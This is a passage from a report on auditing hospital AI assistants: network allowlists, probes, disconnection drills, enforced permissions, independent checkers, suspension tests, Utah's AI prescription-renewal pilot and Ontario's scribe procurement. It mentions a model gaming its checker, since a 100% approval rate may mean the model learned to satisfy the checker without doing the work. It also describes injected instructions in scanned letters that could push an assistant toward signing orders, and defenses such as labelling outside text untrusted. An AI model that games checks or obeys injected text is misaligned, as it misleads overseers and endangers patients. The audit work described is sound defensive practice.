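| Vendor's support staff to the gateway | Yes, on request, for up to four hours | Open for all 30 days | Close it and find out who left it open |
| Gateway to an error-reporting company | No | 212 connections, 17 MB sent | Block it and find out what the company received |

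The last row is the most serious. The gateway sent about 80 kilobytes per connection to the error-reporting company, close to the size of an average request to the vendor (77 kilobytes), so the error reports may contain complete requests, including chart text. Flow records can't confirm this, so the integration engineer causes a request for an invented patient to fail in the test copy and looks for that patient's marker in the error report. She also has to find out why the firewall allowed the connection. The error-reporting company may rent servers from the same hosting company as the vendor, and somebody may have approved all of the hosting company's addresses.

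The vendor should also supply a map and flow records for its own servers. The auditor can check these against the hospital's, for instance on the 9,064 requests, but has no independent recording of the vendor's other traffic.

### Sending a harmless probe

Flow records show which connections the assistant made in a month, but not whether the firewall would have blocked a connection nobody tried. To test this, the auditor sets up a server at an address that is on no allowlist and gets written permission from the hospital and the vendor. The integration engineer then tries to send a short nonsense phrase, with no patient data, from the gateway to that server.

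The auditor also sends the phrase from another network to confirm that the server works, and the engineer confirms that the gateway can still reach the vendor. Without these checks, a broken server or an unplugged cable would look like a successful block. A second server, rented from the vendor's hosting company, shows whether the allowlist is too broad. The vendor's engineer repeats the probe from inside the sandbox while the auditor watches.

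Only one manager on the hospital's security team should know when the probe is coming. The hospital passes if the firewall refuses the connection and, within an hour, someone on the team traces the attempt to the gateway and calls its owner. If the firewall blocks the probe but nobody notices, a compromised gateway could keep trying to connect for months. If the team notices but the phrase still reaches the server, real data would already have leaked.

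The health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) checks for both prevention and detection when it simulates attacks. Its report *A Small Southeastern Hospital Had Effective Cybersecurity Controls* describes a hospital that had effective controls against the simulated attacks and flagged the testing as suspicious. Another OIG report, *The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network IT Systems Cybersecurity Controls*, identifies 22 weaknesses, mostly in network monitoring, in a system that a contractor runs for the national transplant network. Both audits covered general cybersecurity rather than AI, but they show that auditors need to test detection separately from prevention.

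A probe tests the firewall's rules only as they are on that day. *Permission Denied* checked its barriers before the agent started, to avoid mistaking a broken barrier for a failure by the agent. A hospital could similarly run the probe automatically every night and after every change to the firewall. Staff would soon learn to ignore a nightly alert, so the auditor still needs an occasional surprise probe to test whether anyone responds.

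### Nine agents at a health technology company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) is a rare published account of containment in health care. It describes a security design for nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. Saikat Maiti has a commercial interest in the subject, because he is vice president of trust at Commure, a health AI company, and founded the security firm nFactor Technologies. The agents did research and development, operations and security work, so they are rather different from the example assistant.

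His threat model has six parts: exposed credentials, misuse of an agent's ability to run commands, data leaving over the network, injected instructions, excessive database access, and machines whose settings drift apart. He based it partly on a two-week experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which agents built with the same software disclosed 124 email records to someone who had no right to them.

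Maiti addresses these threats with four layers of defense. The first runs each agent in a sandbox based on gVisor, software that intercepts an agent's calls to the operating system. He reports that this adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, which hardly matters when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. The second is a credential broker, and the third is a separate allowlist for each type of agent. The fourth labels outside text as untrusted in the agent's instructions. He calls this layer the most brittle because it works only if the model follows the labels.

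On 11 March 2026 another AI agent with access to all nine machines audited them and found four high-severity problems. On one machine, a startup file contained 12 credentials, and every program could read another file holding credentials. A second machine also had a credential file that every program could read, and a third had a cloud key in its startup file. The other six machines had nothing above low severity. The auditing agent fixed all four high-severity problems the same day by removing the credentials from the startup files and restricting access to the other two files. Maiti doesn't report replacing the exposed keys, which would matter if anyone had already copied them. Medium-severity problems with stray credential files on two machines remained open.

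These findings concern stored credentials and file permissions, and provide no evidence that the network barriers worked. Most of the barriers weren't yet in place. Maiti calls the four-layer design the "current migration target". The newest live machines logged outgoing connections and filtered DNS lookups, but had no allowlist for each agent, no gVisor sandbox and no credential broker. Maiti also reports results from a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps span 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March.

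Maiti matches the design's layers on paper to the 11 cases from Shapira and colleagues, but he didn't measure whether the design stops attacks. He reports no probe, count of blocked connections or simulated attack on the fleet. He claims coverage of all 11 cases in his abstract and nine in his conclusion, while his table lists direct defences for eight and a partial one for a ninth. The other two cases are a problem with a model provider and an example of helpful behaviour that needed no defence.

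According to the paper, the agents reach their model through Amazon's Bedrock service, but none of the three published allowlists includes a Bedrock address. An auditor reconciling even these lists would have to question the omission. The paper provides a useful catalogue of threats and a design to copy, but a hospital that adopts the design still has to test it.

### What an allowlist lets through

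An allowlist doesn't control which data are sent to approved destinations. Maiti's operations agents are allowed to contact Slack and Telegram, and a firewall that checks only destinations would let through a patient's chart as well as a message about staffing. The hospital in the earlier sepsis example sent out whole charts for eleven months, and it would have passed every test in this section because the address was approved.

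A proxy can decrypt outgoing traffic and search its contents, which HHS describes as a way to find malicious data. But the proxy then holds readable charts, so it needs as much protection as the record system. It also can't easily detect when a psychiatric note doesn't belong in a request. The marker test for data separation is better suited to checking this.

Remote support is a legitimate exception to the rule against incoming connections, because the vendor's engineers sometimes have to repair the software. HHS advises hospitals to make vendors' access temporary and limited to what they need, and to segment it from other networks when it has to be continuous. The auditor can ask for the last ten support sessions and check who opened each one, who closed it and what the engineer did. Updates are another exception. Because they bring new code into the hospital, the gateway should accept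 only packages with the vendor's digital signature. The auditor can compare the times in the update log with the flow records.

The hospital's own records show its traffic with the vendor's address, but not which other computers the vendor's servers contact. For that, it has to rely on the vendor's records, an outside assessor's report or a test that the auditor watches. The hospital is therefore promising the board more than it can know. It could promise only that its own gateway exchanges traffic solely with listed addresses, and state when the vendor last demonstrated containment on its servers.

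### Cutting the outside link

After a breach at the vendor, the hospital may have to cut the assistant off within minutes. A disconnection test is a planned exercise that shows whether care can continue safely without it. A clinic that has shortened its appointments because drafts arrive automatically could fall behind within an hour, even if its clinicians say in interviews that they could easily work without the assistant. Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* raised a similar concern about AI that reads scans while the patient is still in the room. Hospitals redesign care around such a system, so they can't simply replace it with another one if it fails.

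The exercise should use a test copy of the record system and invented patients. Researchers have already built suitable settings for larger failures. *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* describes a simulated night shift on a six-bed ward, where actors played three of the patients and the other three appeared only on the central monitor. *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation* (Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) describes four linked intensive-care cases in which doctors had to manage acute illness during a cyberattack without their usual treatment methods. In *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*, staff took seven simulated outpatients from registration to payment while the record system was down but the network still worked. For the example assistant, the record system would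 stay up and only the outside link would fail.

The integration engineer blocks the main link at two o'clock, while one doctor is about to press the button, another is waiting for a draft and a third has an unsigned draft open. The gateway should switch only to the vendor's backup address. Half an hour later, she blocks that address too. Within seconds, the screen should show that the assistant is unavailable, that it has created no new draft or order, and that the doctors should write their own. Observers time how long each doctor takes to understand this, and they check the notes and orders the doctors write by hand.

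A silent failure would be much more dangerous. *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* warns that a system that fails silently may keep influencing decisions long after it becomes unreliable, and recommends safe modes that keep people in control. The assistant would fail this part of the test if it showed a stored draft from an earlier visit without marking it as old.

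The engineer restores the link at four o'clock. Any requests that were waiting should have expired. Otherwise, the assistant could propose an antibiotic based on two-hour-old data after the doctor has prescribed one by hand, and the patient might get both. The auditor looks for duplicate orders or notes and checks that the log shows when the link was down. The engineer then repeats the harmless probe, in case somebody loosened the firewall to get the assistant working again.

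Nobody should improvise this test on live patients, because the same link may also carry laboratory results or another department's software, and staff may have no written procedure for working without it. A hospital may need months to prepare. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at Ulm University Hospital in Germany that simulated a complete IT failure and took eight months to prepare. Over those months, the share of assessed units with their own emergency plan for such a failure rose from 1.7% to 86.7%.

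On an afternoon in May 2022, the hospital compressed the first 72 hours of the simulated failure into three hours, with observers in every participating unit. Most staff in those units had not prepared for it, but their departments had new plans and paper forms. Participants rated the exercise at 85% but the existing preparations at only 34%. Pfenninger and colleagues concluded that the months of planning had improved the hospital's resilience more than the exercise itself. Three hours can't reproduce three days of tiredness and growing backlogs, so the results probably understate the strain of a real failure.

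Hospitals without that preparation have had to improvise during real attacks. According to *When all computers shut down*, an orthopaedic service in Ireland transferred patients using printed images, secure messages and sometimes WhatsApp, which raises privacy concerns and would be illegal for this purpose in Israel. Losing one assistant is a much smaller problem than losing every computer, but unprepared staff would still have to invent a procedure while patients waited. If the hospital later wants to test the live link, it should first pass the simulation, then run the test during planned downtime with extra staff, a clinician who can stop it at any moment and a rehearsed way to restore the connection.

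### On-site and vendor-hosted systems

A hospital that runs the assistant and its model on its own servers can record all the traffic itself, send probes from any part of the system, and cut the outside link without losing the assistant. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* recommends on-site installation with cloud synchronisation as one protection against outages. But the synchronisation adds another outgoing connection, which belongs on the map along with updates and remote support.

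On-site systems can still be poorly contained. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards institute NIST, argues for protecting each resource directly because its network location is no longer the main factor in its security. In HHS OIG's *A Large Northeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls* (2025), auditors found weaknesses in two systems that the hospital managed itself. Hospital policy required a security analysis of new systems, but the hospital had relied on settings recommended by an IT vendor, which lacked the necessary controls. Both systems were for project management, and the hospital said that neither contained patient data.

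A vendor that hosts the assistant for many hospitals can employ more security specialists than most of its customers and fix a fault for all of them at once. But a single breach can expose them all, as in the ransomware attack on the Ontario hospitals' shared IT provider. Outages are another risk of hosting. *To buy or not to buy*, a guide to radiology AI, advises buyers to ask what uptime the vendor guarantees and whether they could still read images by other means if the product went down. Even a guarantee of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of outage a year.

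The choice between an on-site and a hosted system depends mostly on the hospital's staff. A large teaching hospital with engineers on call can use the extra control of an on-site system well. A small hospital with two IT employees may fall behind on repairs and is probably safer with a hosted system, if the contract lists the permitted connections and lets an auditor watch the vendor test them.

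## Testing limits on authority and human approval

A firewall that lets the example assistant's pending orders into the record system would also let in signed orders, because both use the same approved connection. The example hospital therefore relies on two other controls to keep the assistant from prescribing the drugs it proposes: a software limit that is supposed to stop it from signing orders, and the doctor's approval.

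### A ladder of authority

A system's authority depends on what happens to its output before a person looks at it. A system can read or summarise data, draft a document, recommend a decision, queue an action for someone to release, or carry out the action.

In the earlier drill, the assistant reads the medication list of the woman with the urinary infection, summarises three years of letters in a paragraph and drafts the visit note. If it only recommended treatment, it would show the name of an antibiotic on the screen. Instead, it queues a complete order, with dose and duration, that goes to the pharmacy once signed. If it carried out the action itself, the pharmacy would receive an order that nobody had read.

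A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation can ignore it. A queued order looks similar on the screen, but it stays in the chart until someone removes it, and a colleague in a hurry might sign it.

A higher step on the ladder isn't always more dangerous. A summary that leaves out an allergy can do more harm than an automatic reminder to book a blood test. The ladder shows how many chances people have to stop an error, and the hospital still has to judge how bad the error would be.

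### From a table to enforced permissions

One system can have different levels of authority for different tasks, so the hospital should set limits for each action. The limits for the example assistant might look like this.

| Action | Step | Who must approve | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the open patient's chart | Read | The doctor, by pressing the button | A temporary pass for that patient and visit, covering only the listed data |
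| Summarise past notes and letters | Summarise | The doctor, when she signs the note | A summary can enter the chart only as part of a draft |
| Save a draft note | Draft | The doctor, by signing | The account can create drafts but can't sign them or change signed notes |
| Suggest a drug | Recommend | The doctor decides | The suggestion is plain text and triggers nothing |
| Place a pending order | Queue | The doctor, by signing | The account can create only pending orders, and only for listed drugs |
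| Sign, change or cancel an order | Carry out | Forbidden to the assistant | The record system rejects the command |
| Send a message to a patient | Carry out | Forbidden to the assistant | The account has no access to messaging |

The vendor could implement the row on signing by adding "never sign an order" to the assistant's standing instructions. The model would usually comply, but a misleading letter or an update could lead it to sign an order anyway, and the hospital would find out afterwards. If the record system enforces the permission instead, it rejects the command to sign whatever the model writes.

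To enforce the table, the integration engineer gives the assistant its own account with only the permissions it lists. When a doctor presses the button, the record system issues a token, a digital pass that specifies the patient, the visit and the permitted actions and expires after 15 minutes. The assistant's software attaches the token to every request, and the record system checks it each time. The system rejects a request for another patient's chart because the token specifies a different patient, and it rejects a signing command because this account's tokens never include signing.

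The doctor signs with her own login. The record system ties her signature to a hash of the order she saw, so if the dose changes afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the order doesn't reach the pharmacy.

Some hospitals may let the assistant work under the doctor's login because that takes less effort to set up. The assistant then has all the doctor's permissions, including signing orders, and only its instructions stop it from using them. Some record systems may not separate permission to place an order from permission to sign one. In that case, the hospital needs a small program between the assistant and the record system. The program holds the wider permission and passes on only pending orders.

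### Fixed commands, independent checks and rules at every step

The simplest authority limit is a fixed set of commands. The model's output has no effect unless ordinary software can translate it into one of, say, five commands, none of which signs an order. Hyperscribe, the scribe that logs each of its stages, uses such commands to change the chart. An auditor can read the list in a minute and test all of it in an afternoon. But the list restricts only the type of action, so "Place a pending order" is permitted even if the drug could kill the patient.

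An independent checker examines the content of each action too. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe one for coordination work, such as moving a patient from a hospital to a nursing facility. A language model proposes an action, for instance sending a referral, but has no permission to carry it out. A separate program compares the proposal with a frozen copy of the patient's data and with the current rules of the hospital and the insurer. It checks whether:

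1. the action is within the system's scope and permissions;
2. every claim points to a source;
3. the required earlier steps are complete and no rule prohibits the action;
4. the proposal is complete and consistent;
5. a named person is responsible and has signed, if the risk calls for it.

The program stops at the first failure. It then either returns the proposal for revision or blocks it and alerts a person.

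Each proposal leaves a decision record with the data the checker used, the rules it applied and their versions, the rejected alternatives, the verdict, the signatures and the result. The records form a hash chain. For the disputed antibiotic, such a record would have shown which drug-interaction rule the software applied, if any.

ClinGuard also adjusts the system's authority over time. At level 0 the system only drafts, at level 1 a person approves every action, and at level 2 the system may do certain low-risk administrative tasks alone. A circuit breaker lowers the level automatically after near misses, long delays or a cluster of blocked proposals. An approval rate of 100% can also set off an alarm, because the model may have learned to satisfy the checker without doing the work properly.

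Wu and colleagues tested the checker on a workstation rather than in a hospital. They took 200 proposals based on synthetic patients and 100 based on real patients' records, and made five versions of each with one fault per version: a missing prerequisite, an invented policy number, a skipped checkpoint, outdated patient data or a half-finished task reported as complete. A fault counted as caught only if the relevant check responded to the faulty version and not to the original. The checker caught 91.1% of the 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% of the 500 in the real-record set. In the synthetic set, it caught four of the fault types 99% to 100% of the time, but missing prerequisites 56.5% of the time. All the original proposals already lacked a required document, which often set off the same check, so the added fault did not count as caught.

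The checks took about a tenth of a second in a process that lasted about 25 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. However, the checker approved none of the proposals, partly because the records lacked required forms and insurance details. The experiment therefore shows that particular checks respond to particular faults, but not how often the checker would approve sound proposals. Staff who had to clear every proposal by hand would soon want to switch it off. Wu and colleagues also derived the faults from the checker's own rules, and they acknowledge the need for an independent set. They haven't built the connection that would write to a commercial record system, and a trial at Duke University is only planned. Three of the five researchers are inventors on a pending patent application for the methods.

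ClinGuard intervenes just before an action changes something, whereas Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose checking rules at every step, including steps that only analyse data. They divide a system into "skills" that each perform one clinical task. Each skill has a card stating its intended patients, inputs, exclusions, version and required human review. The software blocks unregistered skills and any use of a registered skill outside its limits. In their osteoporosis example, it could block a skill that screens CT scans if the scanner's settings fell outside the range for which the skill had been validated. This would keep the error out of the fracture-risk score and treatment plan that other skills produce. Repeated overrides by clinicians, falling accuracy, bias against a group of patients or safety events can lead to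 a skill being restricted or suspended. The nine osteoporosis skills are a specification, and Xu, Bao and colleagues report no test of the design.

| | Fixed commands | Checker before each change | Rules at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can stop | Types of action that aren't on the list | A listed action that breaks a rule for this patient | Unsuitable data or analysis earlier in the work, as well as the action |
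| Can miss | A permitted command with the wrong content | Errors that no rule describes | Errors that no rule describes |
| Main burden | Very little upkeep | Every rule needs an owner, and work stops if the checker fails | The most rules to maintain and the most possible alerts |
| Evidence | A hospital can test every command itself | Laboratory tests with planted faults | None reported |

The example assistant has one button and few actions, so a fixed list of commands and a checker for dangerous drug combinations would probably meet most of its needs. Rules at every step make more sense where several tools pass results to one another.

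### What a proof can and can't establish

A hospital that relies on rules has to know whether they do what it intends, especially when one rule can override another. Testers usually try examples, but formal verification uses a program called a solver to search for any input that would break a stated requirement.

Let *D* be all possible sets of patient data, *R*(*x*) what the rules do with one patient's data *x*, and *S* the requirement, such as "never queue two drugs on the hospital's list of dangerous combinations". The solver looks for an *x* such that

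*x* ∈ *D* and not *S*(*x*, *R*(*x*))

If the search finds a counterexample, the hospital has a specific example of a patient for whom the rules fail. If it proves that there is none, the requirement holds for every possible input. If it runs out of time, the hospital has no answer and shouldn't treat the rules as safe.

Testing with individual examples tends to miss faults that depend on rare combinations of conditions. Suppose a fault appears only when six conditions coincide, and each is independently true in a quarter of random inputs. The fault then affects one input in 4,096, and a thousand random tests have a 78% chance of missing it.

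*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint from the healthcare organisation Waymark, compares the methods on CIV-Bench, a set of 832 invented clinical rule sets and state machines. A state machine describes how a case can move between states, such as from "need recorded" to "need resolved" over several visits. In 612 of the items, the rules could break their safety requirement.

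| Method | Violations found, of 612 | Wrong verdicts | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as a judge | 602 | 17 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 43 | 0.004 seconds |

The leading language model did as well as the solver, but its verdicts are a different kind of evidence. The solver's result covers every input, while a model that judged 832 items correctly may be wrong about the next one.

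Three physicians also examined 30 items that a clinician could read. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations, but only one of the four that depended on six conditions. The panel was small, but the result is a reason not to let a committee approve complicated rules just by reading them.

The team then translated three published guidelines into rules, including one for feverish infants aged 8 to 60 days. For that guideline, the solver checked all 1,696 combinations of age and test results and confirmed that the correct translation never sent a high-risk infant home. When the team left out one blood-count criterion, as a programmer might, the solver found a case in which the rules would discharge a 22-day-old with a high count.

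A patient can be harmed even when a proof about the assistant's rules is correct. Suppose the hospital proves that the assistant never queues trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for anyone whose medication list includes spironolactone. If another clinic had prescribed the spironolactone and nobody had added it to her list, the woman in the drill would still have received both drugs. The same could happen if programmers later changed the live software but not the copy that the solver examined. A proof that the assistant follows the hospital's list of dangerous combinations also helps little if the list omits this pair.

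The preprint does not claim that the rules are clinically right or that they match a deployed system. Its team also found during the study that their verifier had briefly reported a timeout as a proof of safety. An auditor who receives a proof should ask for the requirement in plain words, a clinician's review of that requirement, and evidence that the live system runs the same rules.

### Forbidden actions, spare permissions and expired approvals

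Besides running the signing command from the earlier criterion, a tester uses the assistant's account in the same test copy to try to open another patient's chart, rewrite a signed note, cancel a colleague's order, order a drug that isn't on the list, message a patient and grant the account a new permission. The tester also places a pending order, waits until a doctor has opened it and then tries to double the dose. This change may well succeed, because software often needs permission to correct its own pending orders, and the doctor could then sign a dose she never saw.

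The tester sends every command directly to the record system's interface, then uses a scanned letter to try to get the model to attempt the same actions. The direct commands matter most because the model may decline to act on the letter, which would leave the permissions untested. The system passes if it rejects and logs every forbidden command and still accepts the permitted ones. If the test didn't check the permitted commands, an account that had stopped working would pass.

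Next, the auditor compares the permissions the account holds with those it needs. The administrator exports all of them, including any inherited from groups, and the auditor checks them against the inventory and 90 days of use. For example, the assistant might hold 14 permissions and have used six. Of the other eight, five came with a standard "clinician" role that someone assigned to save time, two date from the pilot, and one is for a yearly data correction. The hospital removes the first seven and records why it keeps the last.

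Approvals should expire. A doctor might review a queued order in the morning and sign it after lunch without noticing that the laboratory has since reported a high potassium level. The tester captures a valid approval in the test copy and resubmits it after the time limit, after a change to the patient's allergies, with a different dose, and for a second order. The system should refuse it each time. ClinGuard's results with outdated patient data suggest that such refusals are technically feasible.

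### Timing a suspension

If the assistant starts tripling doses, the hospital has to stop it quickly, at any hour. Wu and colleagues report that ClinGuard's kill switch took 0.131 milliseconds and its circuit breaker, which trips when the rate of blocked proposals is high, took 0.472 milliseconds. Those times cover only the software. Most of the delay in a hospital is likely to come from people, who have to recognise the problem, find someone with the authority to act and locate the switch.

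In a realistic test, the auditor hands a ward pharmacist a description of an invented fault on a Saturday evening and times the response. Staff use the real on-call list but suspend the assistant only in the test copy.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:00 | The pharmacist reads the description |
| 19:06 | She calls the IT desk |
| 19:31 | The engineer on call answers but isn't allowed to suspend a clinical system |
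| 20:10 | The medical director agrees by phone |
| 20:14 | The engineer disables the assistant's account |
| 20:29 | The last token expires, and the assistant can no longer place orders |

It took 74 of the 89 minutes to disable the account. Access continued for the other 15 because the engineer blocked new tokens but forgot to cancel those already issued. The hospital could shorten the 74-minute delay by letting any duty pharmacist suspend the assistant and requiring the medical director's approval only to restart it. If someone suspends a drafting tool by mistake, staff only have to do some extra typing, so it makes sense to let more people suspend it.

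The auditor also checks what happens to orders already in the queue. They should carry a warning or be removed, because doctors could otherwise go on signing them. If the hospital has an automatic circuit breaker, the tester sends a series of proposals that break a rule to see whether the authority level falls, then sends a normal day's mix of proposals to see whether it stays the same.

### Testing the doctor's approval

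The doctor who signs off has to catch whatever the software limits don't block. Wu and colleagues warn that human review depends on attention and is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite contrary evidence.

A reviewer can't check a proposal without seeing the evidence for it. The auditor watches several doctors review orders in the test copy and records how long they take to get from the proposed antibiotic to the latest potassium result. If the result is four screens away, few doctors will look for it during a ten-minute visit. The auditor also tries to release an unsigned order, to sign with the account of someone who isn't allowed to prescribe, and to sign thirty orders at once. If the system accepts the bulk signature, thirty approvals in the log may come from a single click.

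The log also yields the override rate, the share of proposals that doctors change or reject. Hospitals may take a low rate as a sign that the system works well, but the rate mixes three quantities:

*o* = *e* · *d* + (1 − *e*) · *f*

Here *o* is the override rate, *e* the share of proposals that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that doctors correct, and *f* the share of sound proposals that they change. An override rate of 3% could mean that 3% of proposals are wrong and doctors correct every one. It could also mean that 15% are wrong and doctors correct a fifth of them, so 12 of every 100 proposals reach the pharmacy with an error. A third possibility is that every proposal is sound and doctors change 3% of them out of habit.

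Asking doctors why they made each change helps the auditor separate corrections from preferences. Their answers don't cover errors they accepted, so a pharmacist should also review a random sample of unchanged orders without seeing who signed them. The hospital should investigate if doctors almost always agree with the system or repeatedly override it.

The most direct way to measure *d* is to show doctors planted errors. This belongs in a simulation, since a planted error in the live system could reach a patient. (Planted errors can also be used to measure how good the audit itself is.) Suppose 12 doctors each review the assistant's proposals for 20 invented patients. Five of the proposals contain an error, such as a tenfold dose or a drug the patient is allergic to. Another 12 doctors treat the same patients without the assistant.

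If doctors using the assistant correct 36 of the 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%. If doctors without it avoid the same mistakes in 54 of 60 cases (90%), the assistant's proposals probably made doctors worse at these cases, which the catch rate alone wouldn't show. With 60 decisions, the 95% interval around the 60% runs from about 47% to 71%, and the real uncertainty is greater because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. The catch rate is also likely to be lower in ordinary work, because doctors check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise, and errors in a quarter of the cases keep them alert.

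### Errors that a note doesn't show

Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Reviewers will probably catch these least often, because a note that is missing a diagnosis may still read well, as it did in the experiment with discharge letters.

Software can find some omissions by checking that every allergy, current drug and open problem in the record's lists appears in the draft, or that someone has recorded why it doesn't. Rules can also track unresolved items between visits. The random tests on CIV-Bench missed 27 of the 528 more realistic violations, but the solver found them. In all 27, the rules dropped something, such as a patient's treatment preference or an unmet social need, only after a particular sequence of visits.

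Neither method helps with a fact that appears only in a scanned letter or that the patient mentioned in passing. For a sample of visits, the doctor can write down the three most important facts before opening the draft, then check whether the draft includes them. This takes a minute or two per visit, which is too long to do for every patient but manageable for twenty a month.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal

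Utah has been piloting an AI system that is supposed to gain authority in stages. The system, owned by the telehealth company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets its limits. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The system may authorise renewals only for drugs on a fixed list of about 190, and only for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

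Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their medicine. The system then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It has to pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

Under the agreement, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they review 5% to 10% each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives a different first threshold, 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement's 250 patients, spread over 190 drugs, average little more than one patient per drug, so the system could start renewing some drugs alone before a physician had reviewed a single renewal of them.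 The agreement also names measures, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but doesn't set the level each measure must reach before the next phase.

The state agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, provided they don't deal with the patient directly. In the later phases, a physician's name on a prescription would therefore not be evidence that a physician had read it before it reached the pharmacy.

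In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, reports no serious safety incidents. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Office replies that "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances, but it doesn't explain whether these are permissions in the prescribing software or instructions to the model.

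TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results after five months. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered the referral overcautious in 31% of cases. Physicians who disagreed with a recommended renewal wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, so the 9% disagreement rate doesn't measure how many renewals were dangerous. Nor does agreement establish that a renewal was safe, because the physicians relied on information the AI had gathered and could hardly notice a question it had failed to ask.

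If these rates held in the final phase, a physician would have wanted more information about 90 of every 1,000 renewals the system issued. The monthly review would include only five to nine of those 90.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 lists what dispensing records may lack, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes. The Office still recommended encouraging patients, but not requiring them, to share their full records or accept a free telehealth visit. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude many people, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that pharmacists already give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone. These are fair points about access, but the Office concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot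 treats.

The Office's other argument, that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker. In the same memo, the Office proposes requiring laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which were all on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. An auditor would record the difference between the stated exclusion and the actual list as a governance gap.

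The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language summary of a July Associated Press report, reports that physicians were still checking every decision. By then several drugs were no longer on the list, including one for irregular heartbeat, and Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), by 9 October the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined.

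Doctronic's agreement ran for twelve months from signing, so it was due to end in late October 2026 unless the state granted the single extension allowed, of up to a year. Anyone citing the pilot as a precedent should first check whether the state extended it. If it did not, an auditor can treat the agreement as an expired approval and look for prescription renewals that the system authorised after that date.

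## What published audits and surveys have found

Public auditors have started to examine clinical AI, but they have looked mainly at how governments buy and supervise it and have rarely tested the controls inside a running system. The most detailed account is the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published in May 2026 after an audit that ran from January to November 2025.

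### How Ontario chose its AI scribes

The audit covered AI across the provincial government. One part examined how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, chose AI scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and other health professionals. Supply Ontario approved 20 vendors, and its arrangement with them took effect in April 2025. Health care providers can buy from these vendors but don't have to.

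The auditors read the bids, scores and evaluators' comments, and interviewed officials. They did not examine real patients' notes, so their findings concern procurement and oversight and do not include an error rate for scribes in use.

Vendors first had to declare that their products met certain requirements, such as security controls. Those that did moved on to a second stage, where Supply Ontario awarded up to 530 points and approved vendors with at least 371. As part of this stage, Supply Ontario tested accuracy by sending every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. Each vendor ran the recordings through its own scribe and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed whether the notes were accurate and complete.

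The audit reported errors in the notes of all 20 vendors that Supply Ontario went on to approve. Nine scribes invented content that nobody in the recordings had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes, and six of them did so in both. A chart in the report shows only the six, so people who cite the audit may give either 17 or six.

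These figures are counts of vendors, not notes, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Two recordings are also too few to rank the vendors, because a scribe that gets a drug wrong in one note out of ten would still have an 81% chance of getting it right in both.

The test conditions also favoured the vendors. Supply Ontario didn't ask for a live demonstration, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and sent the best note, or corrected a note by hand despite the signed statement. The auditors report no evidence that anyone did. If any did, their scribes probably perform worse in use than in the test.

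### Points, pass marks and missing documents

Accuracy counted for 4% of the points, and a vendor's presence in Ontario for 30%. In the table, the points for privacy include those for bias, and the points for security include those for outside audits and risk assessments.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
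| Privacy and legal controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| (of which bias controls) | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Security controls | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| (of which outside audit reports) | 20 | 4% | 7 |
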